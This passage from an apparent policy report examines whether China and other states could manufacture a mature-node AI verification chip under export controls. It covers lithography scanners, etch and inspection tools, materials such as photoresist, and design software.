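| 1 September 2023 | Licence required for immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and later, including the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i |
| 7 September 2024 | Licence required for the next band of immersion scanners | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
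| 1 April 2025 | More measuring and inspection tools added | No further scanners |

ASML puts the overlay error of the NXT:1980Di, a version of its NXT:1980i scanner, at about 1.6 nm, just above the limit in the first Dutch rule. Between November 2023 and September 2024, ASML therefore needed American permission, not Dutch, to sell these machines to a Chinese fab that made advanced chips. The second Dutch rule returned the decision to the Dutch government and extended the licence requirement to mature-node fabs.

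Dutch rules require a licence for any destination outside the European Union, so selling an NXT:1980i to a non-EU state other than China would also require one. The government can approve some sales and refuse others, and it can revoke licences it has already granted. At the end of 2023 it partly revoked a licence for NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i shipments, which affected a few Chinese customers.

In *The Lithography Loophole*, a 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the gap between the first US controls in 2022 and the Dutch expansion of 2024 gave Chinese fabs two years to stockpile equipment. They want the United States and its allies to set thresholds based on what a scanner can do, using measures such as wavelength, aperture and overlay. The existing rules use all three, so the disagreement is over where to set the limits and whether to refuse sales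 to the whole of China. For a verification chip, tightening the overlay limit would matter at 28 nm, but even a ban on every immersion scanner would not affect production at 65 nm.

ASML's dry machines, such as the 193 nm NXT:1470 and the 248 nm NXT:870, fall outside both steps of the Dutch export controls. Neither model can meet the resolution threshold, regardless of its overlay accuracy.

Japan introduced its own controls in July 2023. Nikon is the only Japanese company that makes immersion scanners, and its advanced models need an export licence. Nikon also sells dry 193 nm and 248 nm scanners, while Canon's conventional range stops at 248 nm. The advanced-lithography controls don't cover these machines because their resolution is too coarse. If ASML refused to sell to a state or service its machines, that state could therefore try to buy a dry 193 nm scanner from Nikon or a 248 nm one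 from either company, unless Japan restricted the buyer on other grounds.

Canon also makes nanoimprint machines, which do fall under the controls. They press a patterned stamp into a soft film, so they can form very fine features without a scanner's lens. Rhodium Group describes the technology as unproven but a possible way around restrictions on DUV machines. The US list already covered machines that could imprint features of 45 nm or less, and in 2024 BIS added limits based on overlay. A state making a 65 nm chip has little reason to adopt an unfamiliar process when ordinary dry scanners are easier to buy.

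### The scanners China already has

China bought immersion scanners in large numbers before the rules tightened. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of sales in 2024. They apply that share to the 129 scanners ASML shipped worldwide that year and get about 90 machines, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. The estimate could be quite inaccurate if the 70% is a share of revenue rather than of machines, since newer immersion models cost more than older ones. ASML's total sales to China in 2024 were nearly $12 billion, more than a third of its revenue.

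The size of the total fleet is less certain. The American Enterprise Institute report gives "several hundred" both for all of China's DUV machines and for its immersion scanners alone. @lithos_graphein's estimate of about 350 advanced foreign machines is in the same range, but neither figure is a fab-by-fab count. China probably has many more dry scanners. ASML shipped 245 worldwide in 2024, and Chinese fabs have been buying them from all three foreign manufacturers for decades.

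Chinese purchases of lithography scanners are likely to slow. In October 2025, ASML said it expected its sales to China to fall significantly in 2026 after two very strong years. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) describes Chinese fabs trying to get more out of older DUV equipment as access to the best models tightens. But making a verification chip depends more on the machines already installed than on new deliveries.

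China uses this fleet to make chips that are far more demanding than a verification chip. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips in 2022, which it made without EUV machines by exposing the finest layers several times on immersion scanners. It is developing a 5 nm process that Fedasiuk and Torres estimate costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. They expect Chinese fabs to be able to print the 1.6 million processor dies that Huawei wants in 2026. SMIC also offers 65 nm, 40 nm and 28 nm processes, which avoid most of the difficulty because each layer needs only one exposure.

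The example order would take so little scanner time that China could make the chip at any of the three nodes without buying another scanner. Fedasiuk and Torres put the speed of a typical ASML immersion scanner at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. The 28 nm version of the chip needs about 740 wafers for 10 million good chips. Even if immersion scanners printed every layer, with 45 exposures per wafer, the order would need about 33,000 exposures, or five days on one machine at the lower speed.

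### Scanners made in China

The best-known Chinese scanner company is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). Its established 193 nm scanner, the SSA600, is a dry machine with a stated resolution of 90 nm. SMEE has sold many lithography machines for chip packaging, but there is little public evidence that fabs use the SSA600 for volume production.

The 90 nm figure is a line width, not the name of a node. It is fine enough for the wiring of the 130 nm and 90 nm nodes, but slightly too coarse for the 84 nm wires estimated for the 65 nm node.

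A verification chip could avoid that shortfall by using a wider wire pitch. Increasing the pitch from 168 nm to 180 nm would make the layout about 15% larger. The minimum 65 nm version would grow from 17 mm² to just under 20 mm², still within the 25 mm² allowed for the example chip. It is harder to establish whether the machine can also print the contact holes and transistor gates, keep its layers aligned and run for weeks without drifting.

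In September 2024, China's industry ministry included a better dry scanner in a catalogue of domestic equipment that it wanted companies to adopt. The catalogue listed the 193 nm machine with a resolution of 65 nm or better and an overlay of 8 nm or better, which would be good enough for the 65 nm node in a single exposure. Some news coverage at the time mistook the 8 nm overlay for a process node and concluded that China could make 8 nm chips. The catalogue did not name the manufacturer or show that any fab was using the machine.

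*China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, November 2026) reports that SMEE has since shown a new generation of scanners for chip fabrication and packaging. SMEE says the fabrication machines are moving into volume production and that more than 90% of their key components come from China. The rest could still include a foreign lens or laser.

The US tries to prevent Chinese toolmakers from closing this gap. BIS requires a licence for listed American components that will go into Chinese chipmaking equipment. In 2023 it refused a request to exempt equipment for older nodes, arguing that Chinese-made tools would undermine its restrictions on advanced chips. It can therefore be easier for a Chinese fab to import a complete dry scanner than for a Chinese toolmaker to import the parts to build one.

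China has other scanner developers besides SMEE. *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (DIGITIMES, 2026) describes a cluster in the city that includes SMEE, Huawei and newer rivals. In late July 2026, *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) reported that a Chinese company had begun producing immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and the first were due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

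The company is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that the company had delivered its first five immersion scanners and that fabs were beginning to test them for 28 nm production. Coverage three days earlier differed slightly on timing, describing the deliveries as due later in the year. The Information first reported the news, citing two unnamed people familiar with the programme.

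| Chinese scanner | Type | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE SSA600 | Dry, 90 nm resolution | On sale, with little sign of volume use in fabs |
| Scanner in the 2024 ministry catalogue | Dry, 65 nm resolution | Announced |
| SMEE's new generation | Fabrication and packaging machines | Shown in 2026, with SMEE reporting a move into volume production |
| Aishengna's first five machines | Immersion, for 28 nm | Reported delivered, with fab testing under way |
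| Aishengna's next 20 machines | Immersion | Planned for 2027 |

### How soon the immersion scanners will be usable

Forecasts of Chinese immersion lithography differ by about a decade. In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The production report came out a month later, and ASML's shares fell by more than 7% in a day. In *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), ChinaTechNews presented the news as showing that the forecasters were wrong.

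The report and the forecast could both be right. If Aishengna meets its plan, it will have made 25 scanners by the end of 2027, while Chinese fabs probably bought about 90 from ASML in 2024 alone. "Mass production" overstates an output of five machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes it as a move towards limited commercial deployment, which fits the numbers better.

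Delivery also comes well before routine use. A fab has to check that a new scanner aligns layers accurately across thousands of wafers, stays in focus and rarely breaks down. The water in an immersion scanner can also cause bubbles and defects that dry scanners avoid. ASML delivered its first pre-production immersion scanners in 2004, four years before TSMC's 40 nm process entered volume production. A similar interval would take Aishengna to 2030. The interval could be shorter because Chinese fabs already know how to run an immersion process, or longer because ASML had a mature network of suppliers for lenses, lasers and materials.

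James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives a much later date, 2038, for the first viable domestic scanner that can make 7 nm chips. That is a harder target because 7 nm production on immersion scanners requires several closely aligned exposures per layer. James also reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive film used in 193 nm immersion lithography, so a fab with a Chinese scanner might still need Japanese chemicals.

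Most of this debate is about whether China can replace ASML in making AI chips, which are far more demanding to produce than a verification chip. Suppose Chinese immersion scanners processed only 50 wafers an hour and ran a third of the time, and only 10% of the 28 nm chips they made worked. Ten million working chips would then take about 7,200 wafers and 325,000 exposures. Five such scanners could finish in a little over five months, even if they printed every layer.

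That calculation assumes the scanners work well enough to produce some good chips, which is what the fabs are trying to establish. Poor alignment can also produce chips that pass their first tests but fail early, a serious problem for a device that might lock expensive AI hardware when it malfunctions. The first five machines are also going to companies that want them for their own products. Still, a government that treated the verification chip as a priority could plausibly have a small domestic 28 nm run by the end of the decade, years before China could supply its whole industry with immersion scanners.

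### What scanners allow for the example chip

The next table applies this evidence to China for the serviced, cut-off and domestic-tool grades of fabrication, taking lithography alone.

| Version | Serviced foreign scanners | Cut-off foreign scanners | Chinese scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | Yes | Yes | Probably, using dry machines |
| 65 nm | Yes | Yes, for this order | Plausible, but not shown in production |
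| 28 nm | Yes, on installed machines | Probably, if production starts promptly | Not yet, with fab tests under way |

At 130 nm, a fab needs only 248 nm scanners for the finest layers, and China has several possible sources for them. The 65 nm version of the chip needs a dry 193 nm scanner. A single scanner could print the entire order in a few months, so a fab that had several and was cut off from suppliers could use the others for parts. China's own dry scanners appear close to good enough for 65 nm, but a treaty party should want to see working 65 nm chips made with them before relying on that assessment.

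The 28 nm version has the least margin. Fedasiuk and Torres say immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff. The order would take only days of scanner time, so a fab with a working process could probably complete it before the loss of maintenance became critical. Its ability to keep making replacement chips for years afterwards would be much less certain.

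Other states differ from China mainly in that few have a large installed fleet of scanners. A country without one could still equip a 65 nm line with new or second-hand dry scanners, unless it was under broader sanctions. For a 28 nm line, it would normally need an immersion scanner from ASML or Nikon, and its government would have to persuade the Dutch or Japanese government to license any controlled model.

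## Etch, deposition and inspection tools, and process materials

A scanner leaves a pattern in a film of light-sensitive chemicals, and a fab needs eight other kinds of machine to turn that pattern into transistors and wires. Most of these machines come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. These four companies and ASML have 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, according to a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China. American companies are much stronger in these tools than in lithography, so US export rules matter more for them. For mature chips, whether a sale is allowed usually depends less on the machine than on the buyer and what else it makes in the same building.

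### The eight kinds of tool

BIS sorts these machines into the same entries as scanners: 3B001 (licence required for any sale to China), 3B993 (licence required only for certain buyers and uses) and 3B991 (generally no licence required). Another entry, 3B994, works like 3B993. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) moved seven kinds of equipment from 3B001 to 3B993, which made them easier for an ordinary mature fab to buy.

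The controls on deposition tools, which lay down films of metal or insulator, mostly concern much finer chips. One new entry covers machines that put insulator between wires with a pitch below 24 nm. The tightest pitch is about 91 nm at the 28 nm node and 168 nm at 65 nm. A 28 nm process with metal transistor gates comes closer to being affected, because 3B001 also includes some tools that deposit gate metals one atomic layer at a time. TSMC's first low-power 28 nm process kept the older silicon-based gate, and a verification chip could do the same.

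The etching tools controlled under 3B993 include machines that can cut holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, with openings under 40 nm. Memory makers need such holes, but the contact holes in a 65 nm or 28 nm processor are less than ten times as deep as they are wide.

After implantation, furnaces or lamps heat the wafer so that the implanted atoms settle into place. The tools for implantation and heating are harder to separate by node. The 3B994 entry includes some low- and medium-current implanters, a type of machine that mature fabs also use. The 3B993 entry includes equipment that heats the wafer for only milliseconds, which operators of 28 nm fabs often want, though a 65 nm fab can manage with slower heating.

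Cleaning machines remove residue between steps, and polishers flatten the wafer so the next layer prints in focus. Coater-developers spread the light-sensitive film before exposure and wash away part of it afterwards. The advanced cleaning machines on the US list dry wafers with carbon dioxide so very fine features don't collapse. The listed coater-developers are those for EUV lithography. BIS added no polishers in 2024.

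Of the controls in this section, the one on inspection tools comes closest to restricting a 28 nm production line. Entry 3B993 covers machines designed to find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned 300 mm wafers. As a rule of thumb, a fab needs to detect defects about half as wide as its narrowest wires, which means defects of 42 nm at the 65 nm node and 23 nm at the 28 nm node. A tool suited to 65 nm can therefore fall well outside the control, but a good 28 nm tool could easily be covered.

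| Tool | Could a 65 nm line avoid the 3B001, 3B993 and 3B994 versions? | Could a 28 nm line? | Chinese makers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Yes | Mostly, depending on the gate | Naura, Piotech |
| Etching | Yes | Mostly | AMEC, Naura |
| Implantation | Probably, with older models | Less certain | Kingstone, Zhongkexin |
| Furnaces and annealing | Yes | Possibly not | Naura, E-Town |
| Cleaning | Yes | Mostly | ACM Research Shanghai, Naura |
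| Polishing | Yes | Yes | Hwatsing |
| Coater-developers | Yes | Yes | Kingsemi |
| Inspection | Yes | Possibly not | Skyverse, Jingce |

We inferred these answers from BIS's explanation of its thresholds, and an exporter would have to check each model. An unlisted fab that makes only mature chips may not need a licence even where the answer is "possibly not".

The treaty parties would also need equipment to check each other's chips. In September 2024, BIS added certain scanning electron microscopes designed for imaging chips to its control list, in a rule meant to match controls in partner countries. A Chinese laboratory could therefore need a licence to buy the best microscope for examining American verification chips.

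### Japan's 23 items

Japan's list took effect on 23 July 2023 and contains 23 items. Eleven are deposition tools, four relate to lithography, three are for etching and three are for cleaning. The last two are a heat-treatment tool and an inspection tool for EUV masks. The list doesn't include implanters or polishers. The rule doesn't name China, but each sale of a listed tool there needs individual approval because China isn't among the 42 partner countries for which exporters can use simplified licences.

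Like the American list, Japan's mostly sets thresholds that describe equipment for advanced chips. For example, it covers only coater-developers for EUV, so Tokyo Electron, which dominates that market, can still supply ordinary ones to a 65 nm line.

The larger difference is in how tools on neither list are treated. One commenter on the 2022 US rules told BIS that allies had not imposed similar end-use controls on their own nationals (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). A Chinese fab that cannot buy an unlisted American etching machine because of the chips it makes may still be able to buy a Japanese one.

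### The advanced-node end-use rule

The US rule first defines an "advanced-node integrated circuit". A logic chip qualifies if it is made at 16/14 nm or below, or if it uses non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon like fins. The same test applies to scanner licences. NAND flash memory qualifies at 128 layers or more, and DRAM, the working memory in most computers, qualifies if its cells are small or dense enough. An ordinary 65 nm or 28 nm verification chip meets none of these tests.

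An exporter needs a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction to a facility in China if it knows the item will help make chips there and that the facility produces advanced ones. The text of the regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, has no exception for simple items or for a mature production line in the same building, so a pump for a 65 nm line needs a licence if the building also makes 7 nm chips.

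BIS normally refuses these applications when the buyer is Chinese. It tends to approve them if the fab belongs to a company from the United States or a close ally. It also says it will review applications case by case if a foreign-made item does the same job and needs no licence under the rule, which could help a mature fab that can show there is a Japanese alternative.

BIS treats each building as a separate facility. But if two buildings are physically connected so that chip production can run across them, and one makes advanced chips, exporters must assume that both do. An exporter can try to show otherwise by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The layout of a campus can therefore determine whether its mature fab can buy American tools. A company that wanted to make verification chips would do best in a detached building with no advanced line.

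The fab also has to convince its suppliers that it doesn't make advanced chips, because an exporter that doesn't know needs a licence to supply it with any chip-related equipment, materials, software or technology on the control list. BIS can also require a licence by writing privately to an individual supplier, so a fab that appears eligible may lose an order without any public change in the rules.

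Export controls restrict packaging less. Their definition of production excludes assembly, testing and packaging as long as these steps don't change the chip's technology level. The separate controls on etching tools for packaging concern stacked chips with vertical connections through the silicon, which a simple security chip doesn't need.

### How Entity Listing changes this

The end-use rule leaves a fab that makes only mature-node chips fairly free to buy tools, but Entity Listing can remove that freedom. In December 2024, BIS added 140 organisations to the list and changed 14 existing entries. The same day, by its own count, it also placed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment.

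*Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2024) mostly added companies other than fabs, including the toolmakers Naura, Piotech, ACM Research's Shanghai unit, Kingsemi, Hwatsing and Skyverse, often with many of their subsidiaries. Supplying them with any item under US jurisdiction now requires a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse. AMEC, one of the largest Chinese makers of etching tools, was not added. Listing a toolmaker restricts the parts it can import, but a Chinese fab can still buy the finished machines.

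The most serious form of listing for a fab is a "Footnote 5" designation, under which the foreign direct product rule covers 3B991 tools suitable for mature nodes as well as the most advanced foreign-made machines. Nine new entries and seven existing ones, including some SMIC affiliates, received the designation, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

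Tools shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries are generally exempt. The rule therefore most affects machines that American companies build in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Tokyo Electron can ship an unlisted tool from Japan to a Footnote 5 fab without US permission.

BIS did not treat all the listed fabs alike:

| Fab | BIS's policy from December 2024 |
|---|---|
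| Wuhan Xinxin | May import many older tools without a licence, under monitoring |
| Pengxinxu and SwaySure | Refusal presumed for advanced tools, case-by-case review for others |
| Si'En Qingdao | Refusal presumed for everything |

The arrangement for Wuhan Xinxin is the most relevant to a verification chip. The exporter must notify BIS 45 days before shipping a tool, report its installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the fab isn't using it for advanced chips. BIS already has a procedure for allowing tool exports to a fab it distrusts, provided it can monitor what the fab makes. The exemption covers only the less advanced categories of tool, which would suit a 65 nm line better than a 28 nm one.

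An earlier case also shows that a listing does not necessarily stop mature production. BIS listed SMIC in 2020 but reserved its strictest policy for items needed only at 10 nm and below, and it kept granting the company licences for other equipment.

The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Companies now restricted accounted for 45% of Chinese revenue at four of the five between 2022 and 2024. Many of those sales came before the restrictions, so the machines are already in Chinese fabs. The committee also suspected that Lam had replaced some sales to restricted companies with sales to newer companies that BIS listed only later.

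BIS tried to close that gap in September 2025 with a rule extending listings to any company at least half-owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November, after a trade truce with China, and the suspension is due to end on 9 November 2026. Assessing a particular fab therefore involves checking whether it is listed, who owns it, and whether the rule is back in force.

The committee recommends a licence requirement or ban, covering all of China, on every tool that can process 300 mm wafers and on the tools' parts and consumables. Unlike the present rules, this would directly affect the 65 nm example chip. A 130 nm version made on 200 mm wafers might not be affected, because fabs use different machines for that size.

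### Can Chinese tools fill the gap?

Estimates of the Chinese share of China's equipment market vary with the method, but all of them have risen.

| Year | Chinese share | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6% | Home market | House Select Committee |
| 2023 | 14% | Home market | House Select Committee |
| 2023 | 9.6% | Value of equipment bought in China | CSIS |
| 2024 | About 25% | Tools installed at fabs in China | Wang |
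| 2025 | About 35% | Tools installed at fabs in China | Wang |

The 9.6% figure comes from *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. That paper also reports an outside estimate of 15%. The two latest figures come from Wang (2026), *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, and don't exactly continue the earlier series. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, reports the same 35% by installation but only 23% by purchase value.

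Lower prices could explain part of that difference. A TechInsights analyst estimates that Chinese tools cost 20–30% less than competing American ones. If 35% of the machines were Chinese and cost 25% less on average, they would account for about 29% of spending. The rest could come from the product mix, because China still imports the most expensive machines, including nearly all its scanners.

China's progress varies by process step. Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, found that Chinese toolmakers gained market share in 2025, particularly in implanters, deposition, and etching and cleaning. Lithography remained one of the weakest segments. Chinese brokers' estimates from 2023 and 2024 commonly gave domestic suppliers more than half of the home market for cleaning tools, but about a tenth or less for inspection tools and coater-developers, which are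 probably the weakest steps after lithography. Tavenner also found that China lost some share in every major category of packaging, assembly and test equipment, which a state needs to finish its chips at home.

Market share is a poor guide to whether China can make one small product, though, because a line for the example chip needs only a few working machines of each type. The head of a Chinese equipment association told Yicai Global that dozens of domestic firms were developing and producing key equipment for every process (*China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*). Hsiao (2026) judges that the industry has largely shown it can build the tools and now has to make money from them (*China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Nine of the ten listed companies Hsiao examined increased their revenue by 13.9% to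 49.1% in the first half of 2026.

Tests by Intel also provide some outside evidence of quality. In December 2025, Reuters reported in The Standard that Intel had tested two wet-etch tools, which remove material with liquid chemicals, from ACM Research. ACM is based in California but does most of its research in China, and BIS had listed its Shanghai and South Korean units a year earlier. Intel was considering the tools for 14A, its most advanced process, but Reuters could not establish whether it had decided to use them. ACM said it had shipped three tools to a major US chipmaker and that some had met performance standards. A tool good enough for Intel to test at 14A is very likely good enough for 65 nm. But wet processing is one of China's strongest areas, so the tests are weak evidence about the quality of Chinese inspection tools.

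Chinese chipmaking tools also still depend on foreign components. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that slow component deliveries could delay the toolmakers' record orders. Even the memory maker YMTC, which has spent years replacing American equipment, is aiming for only 70% domestic tools (Li, 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*). YMTC's chips are far harder to make than a verification chip, but no public evidence shows any Chinese fab running a complete 65 nm line on Chinese tools alone.

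### Did the controls help Chinese toolmakers?

Many people in the industry, including insiders who spoke to Yicai Global, think US-led restrictions sped up the growth of Chinese toolmakers. Before the controls, a Chinese fab had little reason to risk its output on an unproven local machine when it could buy from Applied Materials. The threat of losing foreign supply led fabs to buy from local firms, which gave those firms the production experience they needed to improve.

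CSIS is more sceptical, partly because China set its targets long before the main controls. A 2015 plan called for Chinese suppliers to provide half of the equipment for 90–32 nm production before 2020, and toolmakers' research spending grew very quickly both before and after the restrictions. The 2022 controls also cut these companies off from American parts and engineers that had helped them. CSIS found that growth in their research spending then slowed somewhat, though it acknowledges that this may instead be because Chinese fabs were stockpiling foreign tools, which reduced demand for local ones.

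YMTC's history fits both accounts. In 2019, more than 800 staff from YMTC and its suppliers worked full-time to remove American technology from its supply chain. No significant US controls applied to the company then, but the United States had recently cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, and YMTC feared it might be next.

The domestic share of installed tools rose from 25% to 35% in 2025, after CSIS published its analysis, but this is weaker evidence that controls helped than it seems. Chinese fabs had bought so much foreign equipment by mid-2024 that ASML's chief executive expected purchases to fall while they absorbed it. Such a fall would have raised the domestic share even if Chinese toolmakers had sold no more than before. A worldwide shortage of equipment also pushed some buyers towards local suppliers.

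Most plausibly, export controls increased demand for Chinese tools at every node but limited their supply mainly at advanced nodes, where foreign parts and expertise are hardest to replace. This favours a state making mature chips.

### Photoresist, wafers, mask blanks and gases

Even a fully equipped fab needs a continuing supply of materials, and China imports some of the most important ones from Japan. Few of the imported materials used for mature chips need an export licence. The greater risk is that China depends on a small number of companies in one country for them.

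| Material | US list control | Main foreign suppliers | Supply within China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist for 248 and 193 nm light | Lowest tier, usually no licence for China | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm (Japan) | Some at 248 nm, very little at 193 nm |
| Plain silicon wafers | None | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan) | Large, including 300 mm |
| Mask blanks for DUV lithography | Lowest tier, usually no licence for China | Hoya, Shin-Etsu and AGC (Japan) | Limited |
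| High-purity phosphine and arsine | Licence needed for China | Several countries | Yes |
| Most other process gases | Mostly none | Several countries | Wide range |

Photoresist, the light-sensitive film that a scanner exposes, is the most serious weakness. Japanese companies make most of the world's supply, and each resist is tuned to a particular process, so replacing one can take months of testing. US rules place stricter controls on resists for wavelengths below 193 nm, which mature chips don't use.

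The example order would need little photoresist. Coating a 300 mm wafer once takes about 3 millilitres, so 4,200 wafers with 35 exposures each would use roughly 440 litres. If ten of the 35 layers needed 193 nm resist, about 126 litres of the total would be that type. A state could easily buy this much in advance, but resist usually keeps for only six to twelve months, even in cold storage, so a stockpile would cover one production run but not years of replacements.

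Silicon wafers are much less of a problem. China's largest producers can each make hundreds of thousands of 300 mm wafers a month, so 4,200 is a trivial amount. BIS listed one of them, Shanghai Xinsheng (also called Zing Semiconductor), in December 2024. The listing may make it harder for the company to buy American supplies, but it can still sell wafers to Chinese fabs.

Mask blanks are the coated glass plates on which a mask shop writes the pattern. Thirty-five exposures need about 35 masks, so a few dozen blanks would be enough, including spares. Blanks keep well if stored cleanly. Finished masks can be harder to import, because the US list includes masks for use at wavelengths below 245 nm that have a phase-shift layer, which sharpens the image. A 65 nm chip would probably need some of these for its finest layers. A party making a security chip has good reason to write its masks at home,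 since a foreign mask shop could alter the pattern. SMIC has its own mask shop.

Fabs use phosphine and arsine gases to supply phosphorus and arsenic for doping at every node. Exporting either gas to China at purities above 99.999% requires a licence. Chinese companies also make them, including the Nata group, whose subsidiaries BIS listed in 2024. China's restrictions on gallium and germanium have little direct effect on these steps, since an ordinary verification chip is made of silicon.

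Japan has a strong position in chipmaking materials and could still impose formal controls on their export. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, it began requiring individual licences to ship hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and certain photoresists there. South Korean fabs kept running on stocks and alternative supplies, and Japan lifted the measures in 2023. China would have more time to prepare than South Korea did, but a 65 nm line would still need a domestic 193 nm resist, or regular deliveries of a foreign one, to keep producing replacement chips.

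## Design software and licensed circuit blocks

A fab needs about 35 masks to print the example chip. The design has about 4 million gate equivalents, too many to place and wire by hand, so designers need electronic design automation (EDA) software. Three suppliers dominate the market: the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, an American business with a German owner. A government can withhold this software more easily than a scanner, because customers usually rent it for about three years at a time and need a new digital key to keep using it. But designers need the software only until the masks are ready, and the fab can then print ten million copies of the chip without it.

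### From circuit description to masks

The treaty parties would agree on a circuit description at register-transfer level (RTL). This is code that specifies how data move between registers, the small stores that hold a circuit's state between clock ticks. The design team turns the code into GDSII, a standard file format for the shapes on each layer of the chip. The table lists some of the tools for each step.

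| Step | Main commercial tools | Chinese tools | Open-source tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Synopsys VCS, Cadence Xcelium | X-Epic GalaxSim, UniVista UVS | Verilator |
| Synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler, Cadence Genus | GigaDA RocSyn | Yosys |
| Placement and routing | Synopsys IC Compiler II, Cadence Innovus | GigaDA Aguda | OpenROAD, iEDA |
| Timing | Synopsys PrimeTime, Cadence Tempus | Empyrean XTime | OpenSTA |
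| Layout checks | Siemens Calibre, Synopsys IC Validator | Empyrean Argus | KLayout, Magic, Netgen |
| Mask correction | Siemens Calibre, Synopsys Proteus | Dongfang Jingyuan PanGen | Research prototypes |

Simulation often takes the most work. Engineers run the code against thousands of test cases, because a mistake that reaches the masks means paying for a new set. Synthesis software then converts the code into a list of logic gates, chosen from a library of predesigned gates for the fab's process. Placement and routing software positions the gates, builds the network that carries the clock signal to every register, and adds the wires.

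Timing analysis checks that data travel from one register to the next neither too slowly nor too quickly. Every path has to meet two conditions:

longest delay + setup time + clock skew ≤ clock period

shortest delay ≥ hold time + clock skew

The setup and hold times are how long the data must stay steady before and after the clock ticks. Skew is the difference between the clock's arrival times at two registers. At 100 MHz, the clock period is 10 nanoseconds. If a chip doesn't meet the setup requirement, its owner can slow the clock down to meet it. The hold requirement doesn't depend on the clock period, so a chip that violates it can fail at any speed.

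One layout check confirms that the shapes obey the fab's rules on widths and spacings. Another compares the drawn transistors and wires with the list of gates. The final checks, called sign-off, use tools and settings the fab has approved. The mask shop then corrects the layout for printing.

Each party would go through these steps for its own fab, so the same code would produce two different layouts. An inspector would need the other side's GDSII file to compare with images of sample chips, and a way to confirm that the layout still implements the agreed code. Equivalence-checking software can prove that a list of gates has the same logic as the code. If each party checks the other's files with its own software, a corrupted design tool can't add a circuit without getting it past a checker that the tool's maker doesn't control.

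### Which US rules affect a mature design

Most ordinary design tools fall under entry 3D991 of the US control list, the software counterpart of the 3B991 equipment entry, and normally need no licence for export to China. BIS applies stricter rules to some specialised software.

| Control | What it covers | Does it affect the 65 nm chip? |
|---|---|---|
| 3D006 | Designing chips with gate-all-around transistors | No |
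| 3D992 | Designing several chips and their shared package together | Only if the chip shares a package |
| 3D993, first part | Designing chips that use multipatterning | No, if a version without this feature is available |
| 3D993, second part | Correcting masks for DUV scanners | Yes, for some buyers |
| End-use rule | Designing advanced-node chips for production in China | No |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first of these controls in *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). The rule covers software specially designed to take a chip with gate-all-around transistors from RTL to GDSII, or to optimise its power or timing. In these transistors, which chipmakers need at about 3 nm and below, the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. BIS acknowledged that it can be difficult to tell whether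 a particular tool meets the rule's definition. The control isn't purely American, because the governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, agreed on it in 2021. Mature chips use flat transistors, so they don't need the controlled features.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added the two other entries. Entry 3D992 includes software for planning several pieces of silicon and their package together, and requires a licence for any buyer in China. The example chip is a single piece of silicon. A device with both blocs' chips in one package might need this software, but the parties could package the chips separately and connect them on a circuit board.

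The mask-correction part of 3D993 matters more. BIS was worried that this software could help DUV scanners print features smaller than 40 nm, but the control has no size threshold, so it appears to cover mask-correction software for the 84 nm wires of a 65 nm chip. As with tools in 3B993, the exporter needs a licence only for certain buyers and uses. A mask shop attached to an advanced fab, such as SMIC's, would probably have more trouble getting the software than one that makes only mature masks.

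The end-use rule is narrower in this respect. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, it applies to design software when the exporter knows that a customer will use it to design advanced-node chips that will be made in China. It also covers programs that simulate how transistors behave and how a fab makes them.

BIS also clarified in 2024 that a software key needs the same authorisation as the program it unlocks. If BIS puts a design company on the Entity List, the supplier needs a licence to renew the company's key, even if the company has used the program for years. A state could therefore lose access to tools already installed on its computers.

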